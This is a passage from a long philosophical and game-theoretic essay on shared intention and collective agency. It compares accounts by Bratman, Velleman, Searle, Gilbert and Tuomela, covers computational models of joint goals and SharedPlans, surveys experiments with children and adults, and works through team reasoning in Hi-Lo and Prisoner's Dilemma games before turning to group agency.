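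Ana and Ben must also intend that their more detailed plans mesh, so that both can succeed. They can share the intention to carry the table even while Ana is thinking of the stairs and Ben of the lift, as long as each intends to reach a compatible plan. Their reasons don't have to match either. In Bratman's example, two people paint a house together, one because they hate its colour and the other because they hate the mildew. Ana and Ben must each also intend that they respond to one another as they plan and act, so that when Ben slows down on the landing, Ana slows down too.

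The intentions must be interdependent, with each person keeping theirs only as long as the other does. In the table example, they are interdependent because neither person can lift the table alone. In other cases, neither person would find the activity worthwhile without the other, or they have given each other assurances and would feel released if one of them withdrew. According to *Planning in the We-mode* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2017), Bratman also requires both people to believe that their intentions are interdependent and that they will succeed if those intentions persist.

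The last condition is that all of this is common knowledge. The original 1993 version, which Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quotes, had no separate clause about interdependence. It required only that each person intend the joint activity, that each intend it to come about through their intentions and meshing plans, and that both facts be common knowledge.

Even when Ana and Ben meet all these conditions, they might not carry the table together. They could both let go in fright on the stairs, and the table could slide down to the street by itself. Bratman therefore adds that the shared intention must lead to the result through their responses to one another. This clause is meant to exclude deviant causes, as similar clauses are in accounts of individual action.

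Bratman's account introduces no new kind of attitude and no new norm. If Ana blocked Ben's way or refused to discuss the route, she would fail to take the means to something she herself intends.

### What common knowledge requires

Let *Ep* mean that both Ana and Ben know *p*. Common knowledge of *p* is then

*Cp* = *Ep* ∧ *EEp* ∧ *EEEp* ∧ …,

and so on without end. It is easy to see why the first step is not enough. Suppose that each knows of the other's intention, but Ana believes that Ben hasn't heard about hers. She will expect him to stay at home, since he would have no reason to turn up for a table that he couldn't lift alone. So she may stay in bed, although both of them want to go ahead and both know it.

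Suppose Ana and Ben arrange a time by text message, and messages sometimes get lost. Ben writes "three o'clock". When it arrives, Ana knows the time, but Ben doesn't know that she knows until he receives her reply. Ana doesn't know whether her reply arrived until he answers, and so on. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that no number of such messages produces common knowledge.

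People nevertheless meet at three o'clock. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how common knowledge can come from a single situation instead of a series of steps. When Ana and Ben are face to face with their hands on the table, what each sees is a reason to believe that they are about to lift it and that the other sees this too. Neither has to think through each level of what the other knows. Bratman asks only that the conditions be "out in the open". Weakening the requirement this way is sensible, since two people who had exchanged several texts could carry a table together without meeting the infinite definition.

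### Is the account circular?

If Ana intends that they carry the table *together*, her intention already includes the idea of acting together, which Bratman was supposed to be explaining. Schmid thinks that every account of this type has this problem. He argues that Ana can intend to do her part *as a part* only if she and Ben already intend something together. He prefers to say that they literally share one intention, from which each derives an intention to lift one end. He insists that sharing an intention doesn't put them under the control of a group mind, because each still intends and owns his or her contribution.

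Bratman replies that, in basic cases, people can intend the joint activity under a weaker description. Ana can intend that the table reach the shop through her movements and Ben's. That description would also be true if they had pushed the table there from opposite sides of a screen, each unaware of the other, so it doesn't presuppose any sharing. Bratman's remaining conditions supply the sharing.

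This is a good answer for tables, but it is less clear that it works for a duet. Schmid holds that two musicians who each aim only to perform their own part may get through the score without playing a duet. Bratman could reply that the musicians intend their combined efforts to produce certain sounds, and that interlocking intentions and mutual responsiveness make this a duet. But some activities, such as getting married, may have no neutral description. Bratman would then have to explain simpler activities first and build up to the ones that lack such a description.

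### Can Ana intend what is up to Ben?

In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) raises a different difficulty. An intention settles a question that is up to the person who has it. Suppose a woman and a man jointly decide to lift a heavy sofa. If she has settled that they will lift it, he seems to have nothing left to decide. If she leaves it up to him, she hasn't settled it, and so she doesn't yet intend that they lift it. Each could settle whether to lift their own end in the hope that the other will do the same, but then they would have a common goal and two different intentions.

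Bratman replies that people often intend things that depend on more than themselves, if they can predict the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to work on his tan at the beach this afternoon because he can reasonably expect sunshine. Ana can similarly predict that Ben will intend to carry the table once he knows that she does, because their intentions support each other. Her intention settles the matter partly by influencing his. In a footnote, Velleman accepted that Bratman had refuted the original version of the objection. He kept only the milder complaint that intentions about what "we" will do restate the problem of sharing a decision, in a form that turns out to be solvable.

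Predicting a partner's actions, as one might predict the weather, need not be disrespectful. A predictable act can still be voluntary, and Ben would hardly be offended to learn that Ana had counted on him. Hakli and Mäkelä find the idea less puzzling in terms of plans. A plan for moving a table has to include what both people will do. Someone who commits to it does her own part, checks whether the other person can do his, and perhaps stands ready to help.

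Velleman's solution is that two people can form a single intention by speaking. He defines an intention as a representation that causes what it represents, and by this definition the representation need not be mental. When Ana says "I will if you will" and Ben answers "I will if you will", their words together form a single public statement that they will act, which gives each of them a motive to do so.

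Conditional commitments could leave each person waiting for the other. Let *a* mean that Ana acts and *b* that Ben acts. If each acts if and only if the other does, then *a* ↔ *b*, which is true whether both lift the table or neither does. Velleman avoids this problem by making each commitment conditional on the other person's *willingness* to act rather than on the action itself. Each statement can express the willingness that the other requires, so the exchange can be complete before either person acts.

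### Searle's we-intentions

Searle thought that no combination of ordinary intentions adds up to a shared one. He was criticizing an analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller (1988). On their account, people share an intention if each intends to do his or her part, believes that the conditions for success obtain, and believes that the group mutually believes this. Searle imagined a business-school class whose members have all learned from Adam Smith that pursuing self-interest benefits everybody. Each graduate intends to help humanity by being selfish and expects the others to do the same. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, yet they are not acting together when each goes off to make money. In a variation, the graduates make a solemn pact on their last day to help humanity in this way, and then they are acting together, even if their careers look the same.

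Searle concluded that people who act together have we-intentions, which are attitudes of the form "we are doing this" that can't be reduced to intentions of the form "I am doing this". A we-intention is still in an individual's mind, so Ana could have one without any partner if she hallucinated Ben carrying the other end of a table. A we-intention therefore can't be the whole of a shared intention, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle says little about how different people's we-intentions must fit together. If Ana's we-intention is to take the table to the charity shop and Ben's is to take it to the dump, they don't yet share an intention.

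Searle's business-school case doesn't refute Bratman's account of shared intention, because the selfish graduates don't intend their plans to mesh with their classmates' and wouldn't change course to help one who was falling behind. Searle was right that Tuomela and Miller had left out cooperation, but he treats the attitude behind it as basic, whereas Bratman explains what cooperation involves.

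### Gilbert's joint commitment

Halfway down the street, Ana puts down her end and says she is going home. Ben will probably feel more than disappointed, and may say that she can't just leave. Margaret Gilbert thinks this reaction is a clue to what a shared intention is.

In one of Gilbert's examples, Queenie and Rom are walking to a town to shop. Queenie slows down, and Rom tells her to hurry up or the shops will be shut. She says "Sorry!" and speeds up. Gilbert infers that Queenie owes it to Rom to keep up, since otherwise he would have no standing to rebuke her and she would have nothing to apologise for. When Queenie later says she is going no further, Rom will think that she can't decide this alone. Gilbert concludes that sharing an intention gives each person obligations to the others, and that nobody can cancel the shared intention, or be released from it, unless the others agree.

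She argues that a set of personal intentions cannot have these consequences, because anyone can drop a personal intention without permission. On her account, people share an intention to do something if and only if they are *jointly committed* to intend it as a body. Roughly, they are committed to acting, as far as possible, as if they were a single agent with that intention. They create the commitment when each openly expresses readiness for it and this is common knowledge. Because they made the commitment together, they can only undo it together.

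Gilbert even holds that people can share an intention when none of them personally intends to carry it out. Suppose Ned and Olive agree to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each decides to go only halfway but doesn't tell the other. If a passer-by asks where they are going, Olive can say that their plan is to reach the top, and Gilbert thinks this would be true. A follower of Bratman can answer that they still have an agreement but no longer share an intention. Under the agreement, each still owes the other an explanation for stopping early, but it no longer guides what either of them does, which is the function of an intention.

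Bratman accepts that partners usually have obligations to one another, but explains them by an ordinary moral principle. If Ana has deliberately led Ben to rely on her, it is wrong to let him down without good reason. He thinks that sharing an intention doesn't guarantee any obligation, and offers three kinds of case:

- A pillager and a plunderer raid a village together. The plunderer is lazy, but he can't owe it to anyone to steal more.
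- One person forces another to agree to a game of tennis by threatening to blow up his house, and so is not entitled to the game.
- Two singers perform duets, and each has said openly that she may stop whenever she likes.

Gilbert replies that the obligations in the first two cases are real but not moral. The plunderer has an obligation to his partner to plunder, although all things considered he ought not to do it. The singers, she says, have made a side agreement to waive their obligations. This last answer protects her theory, but if she may treat every case without obligations as one in which the partners have waived them, it is hard to imagine a case that would count against her.

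Critics have also asked how a joint commitment begins. If Ana and Ben must openly express their readiness to each other, they already seem to be doing something together. Others agree with Gilbert that partners have a special standing but think she is too strict in ruling out unilateral withdrawal. Abraham Roth speaks of commitments *to* a partner, which leaves room for views on which Ana may withdraw without Ben's consent.

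### Tuomela's we-mode and planning

Suppose Ana belongs to a residents' association that has decided to clear out its hall. She might carry tables partly because the association needs them moved and partly because she wants one for herself. In Tuomela's later work, she is acting in the *I-mode*, in which people may mix private reasons with the group's. In the *we-mode*, she would set her private reasons aside and treat the association's beliefs and intentions as the premises of her own reasoning. Tuomela holds that the association has intentions only because its members collectively attribute them to it, but that this attribution changes how they behave.

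Hakli and Mäkelä object that Tuomela explains only how members choose their next action. An association that takes three weekends to clear a hall needs a plan, and the plan has to stay in place when new members take over from those who leave. Bratman has a detailed theory of planning but makes little use of we-mode reasoning, so Hakli and Mäkelä propose combining his theory with we-mode reasoning.

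In their version, planning is top-down. The association settles on the best plan for the whole job, and each member works out their own part from it. In Bratman's model, people begin with their own intentions and try to make the details mesh. Suppose Ben notices that it would be quicker to move the chairs before the tables. In the top-down version, he can make the change himself if it affects only his own part, but if it affects the others, he should take it to the association and keep to the old plan until they have had a chance to consider it.

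Hakli and Mäkelä support the combination with an analogy. A person who follows a plan chooses an act because it belongs to a good series of acts, and a person who reasons as a member of a group chooses it because it belongs to a good combination of people's acts. In either case the act, such as carrying a table as far as the hall door, may achieve nothing by itself. Both theories therefore reject the principle that people should judge each act separately, and Hakli and Mäkelä see no reason to reject it for one purpose and keep it for the other. The philosopher Paul Weirich defends the principle, arguing that the value of an act already includes the later benefits it makes possible, so a plan can never justify an act that isn't the best one available. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that, for both Bratman and Tuomela, a commitment itself gives people reasons to act. Their proposal also assumes that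 the members already agree on how to rank plans, but members of many associations disagree about the ranking.

### Joint persistent goals

Computer scientists wanted a definition precise enough to program. In "On Acting Together" (1990), Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes extended the idea of a persistent goal from one agent to several. A joint commitment requires more than Ana and Ben each having a persistent goal of getting the table to the shop. If Ben learns by phone while they are carrying it that the shop has permanently stopped taking furniture, he can drop his own goal and walk away without telling Ana.

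To prevent this, they first define a weak goal. Let MB *p* mean that Ana and Ben mutually believe *p*: both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on. The other symbols are those of Cohen and Levesque's logic, in which AGoal *p* is an achievement goal, ◇ means "now or later" and □ means "now and always". In a slightly simplified form, each agent's weak goal is

WGoal *p* = AGoal *p* ∨ (Bel *p* ∧ Goal ◇MB *p*) ∨ (Bel □¬*p* ∧ Goal ◇MB □¬*p*).

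So Ben has the weak goal in any of three situations: he is still trying to achieve *p*, he believes that *p* is already true and has the goal that both of them believe so, or he believes that *p* will never be true and has the goal that both of them believe that.

Ana and Ben have a joint persistent goal if three things hold, with U again meaning "until":

- MB ¬*p*: they mutually believe that the table isn't in the shop yet.
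- MB (both have the goal ◇*p*): they mutually believe that both want it to get there.
- MB (both have WGoal *p*) U (MB *p* ∨ MB □¬*p*): they go on mutually believing that both have the weak goal until they mutually believe either that they have succeeded or that they never will.

The phone call now has a different result. Ben believes the table will never be in the shop, and he can't have a goal he considers impossible, so he is no longer trying to get it there. But Ana hasn't heard the news, so they don't yet mutually believe that the job is hopeless, and the last condition still applies. Ben therefore still believes he has the weak goal and, if he is right about his own goals, he does have it. Since he neither aims at *p* nor thinks it true, only the third situation fits. He must have the goal that he and Ana both come to believe that the shop won't take the table, and the easiest way to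 achieve it is to tell her. The same reasoning applies if he sees before she does that they have finished. Levesque and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this new goal is also persistent.

A simulation that Milind Tambe described in 1997 shows what can happen without such a rule. Programs were flying a company of helicopters, which waited while a scout went ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its message. Tambe then built a system in which teams had explicit joint goals, so members had to consider what information the others needed.

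Calling Ben's obligation to tell Ana a duty is slightly misleading, because people can neglect a duty and the definition of a joint persistent goal rules out neglect. If Ben leaves without telling Ana, the definition implies that they never had a joint persistent goal, just as Cohen and Levesque's logic implies that someone who loses interest on Thursday had no persistent goal on Monday. Gilbert's account fits ordinary speech better here, because it allows Ben to have shared the intention and then wronged Ana by leaving. This may not matter to an engineer, who can make sure that her programs do what the definition says.

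Requiring mutual belief causes another problem. If Ben can contact Ana only by unreliable text messages, they can never reach mutual belief that the job is hopeless, so neither would ever be released from the commitment. A practical program has to stop after one or two confirmations.

### SharedPlans

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's "Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action" (1996) starts from the plan instead of the goal. It develops the SharedPlans model, which Grosz had begun with Candace Sidner. A group has a *full* SharedPlan when its members mutually believe in a recipe for the whole task, have assigned every step to a person or subgroup that can do it and intends to, and all intend that the whole task succeed. Until then, their SharedPlan is *partial*, and completing it is part of their joint work.

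Suppose Ana and Ben decide to hire a van for the table, and Ben offers to arrange it. Ana must intend *that* he succeed and believe that he can find a firm, but she doesn't need to know which one. Grosz and Kraus distinguish this kind of intention from intending *to* do something oneself, and they don't require a separate joint intention. Their model is therefore close to Bratman's, but it explains more explicitly how people divide up a task when nobody knows all the details.

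The two computational models are good at explaining different behaviour. In a SharedPlan, Ana intends that Ben's steps succeed, which easily explains why she would lend him her driving licence case or hold a door for him. A joint persistent goal doesn't specify who does what. Ben's intention that the table reach the shop can explain why he reports a problem that Ana could help to solve. But it can't by itself explain why he tells her that the whole job is hopeless, because once he believes that, he no longer has the intention. Levesque and colleagues wrote their definition of a joint persistent goal for exactly this situation.

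### Children and spontaneous partners

When two strangers lift a pram up the steps at a station, each sees what the other is doing, but it seems far-fetched that each intends the lifting to proceed by way of the other's intention and through meshing sub-plans. The problem is more pressing with young children, who may be unable to have such intentions at all.

Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello (2006) played two-person games with children aged 18 and 24 months. In one, the child and an adult held opposite sides of a small trampoline and bounced a block on it. Partway through each game, the adult stopped. Every child tried at least once to get him to start again. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans managed some of the practical tasks but never tried to get the adult to resume.

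Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012) tested whether children of 21 and 27 months treat an adult partner who stops as a tool that has stopped working. The children encouraged her just as often when they didn't physically need her to reach the goal as when they did, and more often when she was unable to go on than when she was unwilling. This is good evidence that two-year-olds respond to whether a partner is still trying. It doesn't show that they have intentions about her intentions, and children usually don't pass standard false-belief tests until about four.

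Bratman can reply that his conditions are only meant to be sufficient, and that toddlers may act together in some simpler way. This protects his account from refutation but doesn't explain what the toddlers have in common with Ana and Ben. Butterfill made a related point in 2012. Some psychologists think that children learn to understand other minds partly by acting with other people. If acting together already required a sophisticated understanding of other minds, it could hardly explain how children acquire that understanding.

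Butterfill proposed that people can act together if they have what he calls a shared goal, which requires three things:

- there is one goal to which each person's actions are directed;
- each expects the other to act towards that goal;
- each expects the goal to come about as a common effect of what they both do.

The child on the trampoline can meet these conditions if she wants the block to bounce, expects the adult to help make it bounce, and expects both of them to be responsible when it does. She needs expectations about actions and goals, but no intentions about intentions. Later work by Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia uses a still simpler notion, the collective goal. *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science* defines this as an outcome to which several agents' actions are directed, where this is not just a matter of each action being directed to it separately. Pacherie proposes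 an intermediate, "lite" form of shared intention.

The simpler account fits the strangers with the pram very well, but it leaves out much of what Ana and Ben can do. If they shared a goal but did not intend to make their plans mesh, they might each set off firmly expecting to succeed, Ana towards the stairs and Ben towards the lift. So it is reasonable to treat Bratman's conditions as describing people who plan together in advance, and Butterfill's as describing what is enough for joint action here and now.

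### Whether partners owe each other notice

Gilbert and Bratman both appeal to what people would say about a partner who walks off, and experimenters have begun to test how people actually respond. At around three, children start to treat leaving as something that needs acknowledgement. Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009) tempted three- and four-year-olds away from a game with an adult. Children were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by saying something or handing over a toy, if they and the adult had explicitly agreed to play together. In a companion experiment, the adult stopped playing. Three-year-olds tried harder to bring her back if there had been an agreement, but two-year-olds did not.

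Adults don't seem to need an agreement between partners to expect them to keep working together. John Michael, Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich (2016) showed people videos of pairs whose contributions to a task were either independent or tightly linked. Viewers of the linked pairs were more likely to expect the partners to stay when a more tempting option came up. The viewers were predicting what the pairs would do, not judging what the partners owed each other.

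In six studies reported in 2019, Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar asked about obligation directly. Participants tended to think that people who act together owe each other something, which favoured Gilbert's side. Their later work divided this obligation into parts, and the results were less favourable to her. Participants' answers cast doubt on the idea that a partner has to get the others' permission before leaving, and suggested that this stronger obligation comes from explicit promises. On this evidence, most people would expect Ana to tell Ben that she is going home, but not to wait for him to agree.

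That requirement is weaker than Gilbert's and closer to the rule in Levesque and colleagues' definition, though their rule applies only when the goal has been achieved or is impossible. Bratman could reply that Ana would have to warn Ben even if sharing an intention created no obligations, because he is holding one end of a heavy table and relying on her for the other, and she has an ordinary duty not to let people down. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need partners who lose nothing when one of them leaves without warning.

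## Reasoning about what we should do

Ana and Ben leave the table at the charity shop, go off on separate errands and agree to meet at one o'clock. They forget to say where, and neither has a phone. The only likely places are the café and the bus shelter. Meeting at the café is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the bus shelter is worth 1 to each, and if they go to different places, they get nothing.

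Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game and label the two choices High and Low. Ana and Ben both intend that they meet, and each is willing to fit in with the other, so they may well satisfy Bratman's conditions for a shared intention. But they still have to decide where to go. Almost anyone would choose the café, yet it is hard to explain why a rational person should.

### Why best responses don't settle it

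In standard game theory, each player chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given what she expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability that Ben chooses High. For Ana, High is then worth 2*q* and Low is worth 1 − *q*, so she should choose High if *q* is more than a third. To estimate *q*, she has to consider how Ben will reason, and he will choose High only if he thinks it likely enough that she will. What Ana should expect of Ben therefore depends on what he expects of her, and so on without end.

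If both players choose High, they are in a Nash equilibrium, since each is doing the best thing given what the other does. The same is true if both choose Low. Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality does not rule out the Low equilibrium.

Ana has no idea which choice Ben will make, so she might treat his two options as equally likely. High is then worth 1 to her and Low only 0.5. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, object that if this reasoning were sound, Ben could follow it too. He would then be certain to choose High, which contradicts the assumption that he is equally likely to choose either. This is a good objection if the reasoning is meant to describe perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational. It is weaker if the reasoning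 is meant to describe ordinary people, because if Ana and Ben both guess this way, they will both go to the café and meet.

### Team reasoning

Both Ana and Ben know that meeting at the café is better for both of them. They can't use this fact while reasoning as individuals, because neither of them chooses where *both* will go. In team reasoning, each asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Ana then:

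1. lists the combinations of acts that she and Ben could perform;
2. ranks them by their value to the two of them together;
3. picks the best combination;
4. does her own part in it.

Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the value to Ana of doing *a* while Ben does *b*, and let *U*(*a*, *b*) be the value to the pair. The two ways of reasoning are:

Individual: predict *b*, then do the *a* that maximises *u*(*a*, *b*).

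Team: find the pair (*a*, *b*) that maximises *U*(*a*, *b*), then do *a*.

In Hi-Lo, the best pair is (High, High), so Ana goes to the café. She can find this pair without predicting Ben's choice. In Gold and Sugden's basic version, it is also common knowledge that both players think of themselves as a unit and want what is best for it, so Ana can be confident that Ben will reach the same conclusion. The procedure doesn't determine a choice if two pairs tie for best, as they would if the town had two equally good cafés.

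David Hodgson used Hi-Lo in 1967 in an argument about utilitarianism. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden later developed theories of team reasoning. In *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, Petersson (2016) also counts Tuomela among those who trace such puzzles to the assumption that only individuals are agents.

Colman and colleagues show that team reasoning is not just a way of caring about other people. Suppose that 60% of Ana's satisfaction depends on her own payoff and 40% on Ben's. Meeting at the café is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to her, exactly as before. Other weights that add up to 1 give the same result, because she and Ben always get the same payoff. Gold and Sugden add that a dislike of inequality changes nothing either, since the payoffs are always equal. A wish to return kindness also makes no difference, because when both choose Low, each is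 being as kind as possible given what the other has done.

### When the other person may not join in

Ana shares a garden with an upstairs neighbour she hardly knows. On Saturday each of them chooses whether to weed it or stay in, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoffs, with Ana's first.

| | Neighbour weeds | Neighbour stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Ana weeds | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
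| Ana stays in | 4, −1 | 2, 2 |

Ana and the neighbour each get more by staying in, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both weeded. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which weeding is cooperating and staying in is defecting. Gold and Sugden report that when people play such games once, anonymously and for money, typically 40–50% cooperate.

Let the value to the pair be their average payoff. This is 3 if both weed, 2 if neither does, and 1.5 if only one does. The pair does best if both weed, so if it is common knowledge that both are team reasoners, both will weed.

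The economist Ken Binmore calls this kind of conclusion "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if the payoffs include everything Ana cares about, she must prefer to stay in. Gold and Sugden answer that the payoffs represent what she wants to achieve *as an individual*, and that she may want something different as one of a pair. Their answer is consistent, but it leaves Ana without guidance about which way to think of herself. She can't decide this by means-end reasoning, which can begin only once she has settled whose ends she is pursuing.

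Caring about the neighbour helps more here than it does in Hi-Lo, but it isn't always enough. Suppose Ana and her neighbour each care only about their average payoff, but still reason as individuals. Each then gets 3 if both weed, 2 if neither does and 1.5 if only one does. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has become a game very like Hi-Lo, and if Ana expects her neighbour to stay in, she should stay in too.

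Bacharach thought that people can see a Prisoner's Dilemma either as a problem "for me" or as a problem "for us", much as they can see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Suppose that each person sees it as a problem for us with probability *w*, independently of the other person, and otherwise stays in. A team reasoner now needs the best *plan* for two people who may or may not turn out to follow it. If the plan is to weed, there are three possibilities:

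| Who follows the plan | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | *w*² | 3 |
| Only one | 2*w*(1 − *w*) | 1.5 |
| Neither | (1 − *w*)² | 2 |

The plan's expected value is

3*w*² + 3*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)² = 2 − *w* + 2*w*².

The plan for both to stay in has a value of 2, so both weeding is better when 2*w*² is greater than *w*, that is, when *w* is more than one half. The value of both weeding is 2.48 at *w* = 0.8 and 1.88 at *w* = 0.3. A plan for just one of them to weed has a value of 2 − 0.5*w*, which is always less than 2.

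Ana includes the chance that she herself won't follow the plan, even though she knows that she is reasoning as a team member, because the formula evaluates a plan for both people. It therefore also counts the cases in which the neighbour weeds and Ana stays in, which makes its answer stricter. If she took it for granted that she will weed, weeding would be worth 3*w* + 1.5(1 − *w*), and *w* would only need to be more than a third.

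Bacharach used this model to explain why some people cooperate and others defect. Researchers could also test it. If players know *w* and follow the best plan, either more than half of them will cooperate in this game or none will. A cooperation rate of 45% would therefore count against the model, though not in a game where the team's best plan is to cooperate at lower values of *w*.

### Joining without assurance

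Now suppose that someone who weeds alone gets 1 instead of −1. The average payoff when only one person weeds rises to 2.5, which is more than the 2 each gets if both stay in. Weeding is then the best plan at any value of *w*. Ana should weed even if she is almost certain that her neighbour will stay in, although she would then get 1 and the neighbour 4.

Bacharach can accept this result. On his theory, the unit that reasons changes. Once Ana sees the garden as a problem for the two of them, she wants the best result for the pair, and a half-weeded garden is better for the pair than an unweeded one. She doesn't choose to see it that way. Bacharach thought people are more likely to see a problem as shared when they notice a common interest, and less likely when they notice that the other person could exploit them.

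For Sugden, a team reasoner like Ana is ready to do her part in pursuing the group's objective only if she has reason to believe that the others also think of themselves as members and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty under which each country commits itself by ratifying, but doesn't have to act until enough others have ratified too. Ana may get this assurance from an explicit promise or from experience. If people in her town generally give directions to strangers, for example, she has some evidence that they would do their part in similar practices.

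Sugden's condition requires Ana to have evidence about how Ben reasons, not a prior prediction that he will choose High. It therefore doesn't bring back the regress in Hi-Lo, with each waiting for assurance about the other. If each has reason to believe that the other is a team reasoner of this kind, both can conclude that they should go to the café. Sugden's version also fits how most people feel about doing all the weeding. But it doesn't help two strangers who have no evidence about each other, whereas Bacharach's team reasoner can act on an estimate of *w*.

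### Intentions formed by team reasoning

In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) use team reasoning to explain what makes an intention collective. They begin with a problem for accounts based only on what people intend and believe. Two people want the same resource. If they share it, each gets 2. If one demands all of it and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0. If they fight, each loses 5. By custom, the first person always demands everything and the second always backs down.

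Two people may each intend to do their part, expect the other to do the same, and know that the other expects this. They then seem to meet the core of Tuomela and Miller's definition of a shared intention, although they are hardly acting together. Tuomela and Miller also require a joint goal, and Searle requires cooperation, but Gold and Sugden object that these additions rely on the idea that needs explaining.

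They make a similar complaint about Bratman, but he has a good reply. The second person foresees that the first will take everything, but he doesn't intend this division, because he would be delighted if the first changed his mind.

Gold and Sugden propose that an intention is collective if it results from team reasoning. Suppose Ana goes to the café. Her intention is individual if she goes because she thinks Ben is equally likely to go to either place, and collective if she goes because that is her part in the best combination for the two of them. The act is the same in both cases, and so is the result if Ben turns up, but she reached her decision differently.

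Pacherie bases her "lite" form of shared intention on Bacharach's ideas about framing, identifying with a group and team reasoning. In *Intentional joint agency* (2013), she argues that it requires less understanding of other minds than most accounts do, so it can apply to young children who act together before they have developed that understanding. A child who sees a game as "ours" and does her part in it needs no intentions about her partner's intentions. This advantage over Bratman's conditions depends on which version of team reasoning the child uses. Gold and Sugden's basic version requires common knowledge that both players identify with the group, which is demanding for a two-year-old.

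Team reasoning may not be *necessary* for a shared intention. Ben may have agreed to carry the table after asking only what he himself should do for a friend. Bratman's two house painters, who had different reasons for painting, needn't have ranked anything by its value to the pair. Pacherie accepts that people sometimes need other routes to a shared intention.

Team reasoning may not be *sufficient* for shared intention either. In an experiment, two strangers in separate rooms can each choose High by team reasoning without planning to help each other if something goes wrong. Bratman explicitly excludes such "pre-packaged cooperation" from the activities he wants to explain. When Ana weeds while her neighbour stays in, her intention comes from team reasoning, but nobody shares it. Gold and Sugden can reply that they are describing one member's state of mind, and that a shared intention requires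 matching states in the others. That reply is reasonable, but it means that team reasoning explains only part of the shared intention Ana and Ben have when they carry a table together.

### Testing team reasoning

People's success at Hi-Lo is weak evidence for team reasoning. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which 56 students played two Hi-Lo games. In one, High paid ten times as much as Low, and in the other the ratio was 10 to 9. In each game, 54 students chose High. But students who guessed that their partners were equally likely to choose either option would also have chosen High.

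Colman and colleagues instead used games in which the best result for the pair was not a Nash equilibrium. They recruited 81 people, mostly undergraduates, and paid them according to their choices in one randomly selected game. In the first experiment, participants read four short stories. In each, they chose one of five ways to assign money to themselves and an unidentified partner, and received what they had assigned themselves plus what their partner had assigned them. The table shows the option with the highest total for the pair and the option that paid the chooser most.

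| Story | Best for the pair (self, partner) | Best for oneself (self, partner) | Chose best for the pair | Chose best for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | £5, £6 | £6, £4 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaigning against a test site for genetically modified crops | £4, £6 | £6, £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £5, £6 | £6, £2 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £4, £5 | £5, £2 | 22% | 59% |

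The researchers had written the first two stories to encourage team reasoning and the last two to discourage it. The difference between the two options in the crops story was not statistically significant.

A participant could also have chosen the option that was best for the pair because she cared about her partner. In the charity story, that option cost her £1 and gave her partner an extra £2. But a fixed amount of concern can't explain the pattern, because far fewer people made the same sacrifice in the prize draw, where it gave the partner an extra £4. The story affected their choices, as Bacharach's theory of framing would suggest. Participants might also have cared more about a friend collecting for charity than about a neighbour at a prize draw.

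The same people then played five abstract games with no story. In one of them, each player got £8 if both chose the team option and £6 if both chose the equilibrium option. Across the five games, 53–86% chose the team option and 5–46% the equilibrium option, though in two games the difference was not statistically significant. In every game, more than three-quarters of those who chose the team option expected their partners to choose it too.

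These results are strong evidence against the view that people always seek the highest payoff for themselves. They are weaker evidence for team reasoning, because concern for a partner is again a possible explanation. In the game just described, someone who expected her partner to choose the team option could have raised her own payoff from £8 to £9 by reducing her partner's from £8 to £5. She would have refused if she gave her partner's payoff more than a quarter of the total weight. In three of the five games, people who expected their partner to choose at random would have done better with a different option, so that expectation explains their choices poorly. But in the game where 86% chose the team option, that option also paid best on average against a partner who chose at random.

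In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory. They used coordination games in which players can succeed by choosing an option that stands out, known as a focal point. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players have common beliefs about which options people are drawn to before they reflect, and coordinate by responding to those beliefs. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

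In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed new games to distinguish team reasoning from the simplest guess a player could make, that their partner chooses at random. Participants' choices were inconsistent with that guess, which Colman and colleagues had criticised, so it can't fully explain how people coordinate. The results don't by themselves rule out every kind of guessing, since a player may expect an unreflective partner to favour one option over another.

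## When a group is itself an agent

When Ana and Ben reason as a team about where to meet, the team lasts until they find each other. Ana's residents' association has lasted eleven years. It owns a hall, keeps minutes, and has kept its parking policy even though everyone who first voted for it has moved away.

In 2006 Philip Pettit and David Schweikard distinguished joint action from group agency. People can act jointly for almost any result, including a one-off task such as moving a table. To form a group agent, they have to build a single centre of attitudes, which is one set of beliefs and goals that belongs to the group, guides what members do on its behalf, and stays rational enough over time.

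In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can or will attempt a rescue alone, but they can all see that a human chain would work and that enough others would join it. They form the chain and save the child. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge, nothing about how the group is organised would determine what it would have done. We could only guess what plan such helpful people would have thought of.

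The residents' association is organised to deal with new situations. If the hall roof leaks, the committee meets, votes and pays a roofer, and it would do so even if half its members had joined last month. Pettit describes such a group as having "a plan, as it were, for making plans".

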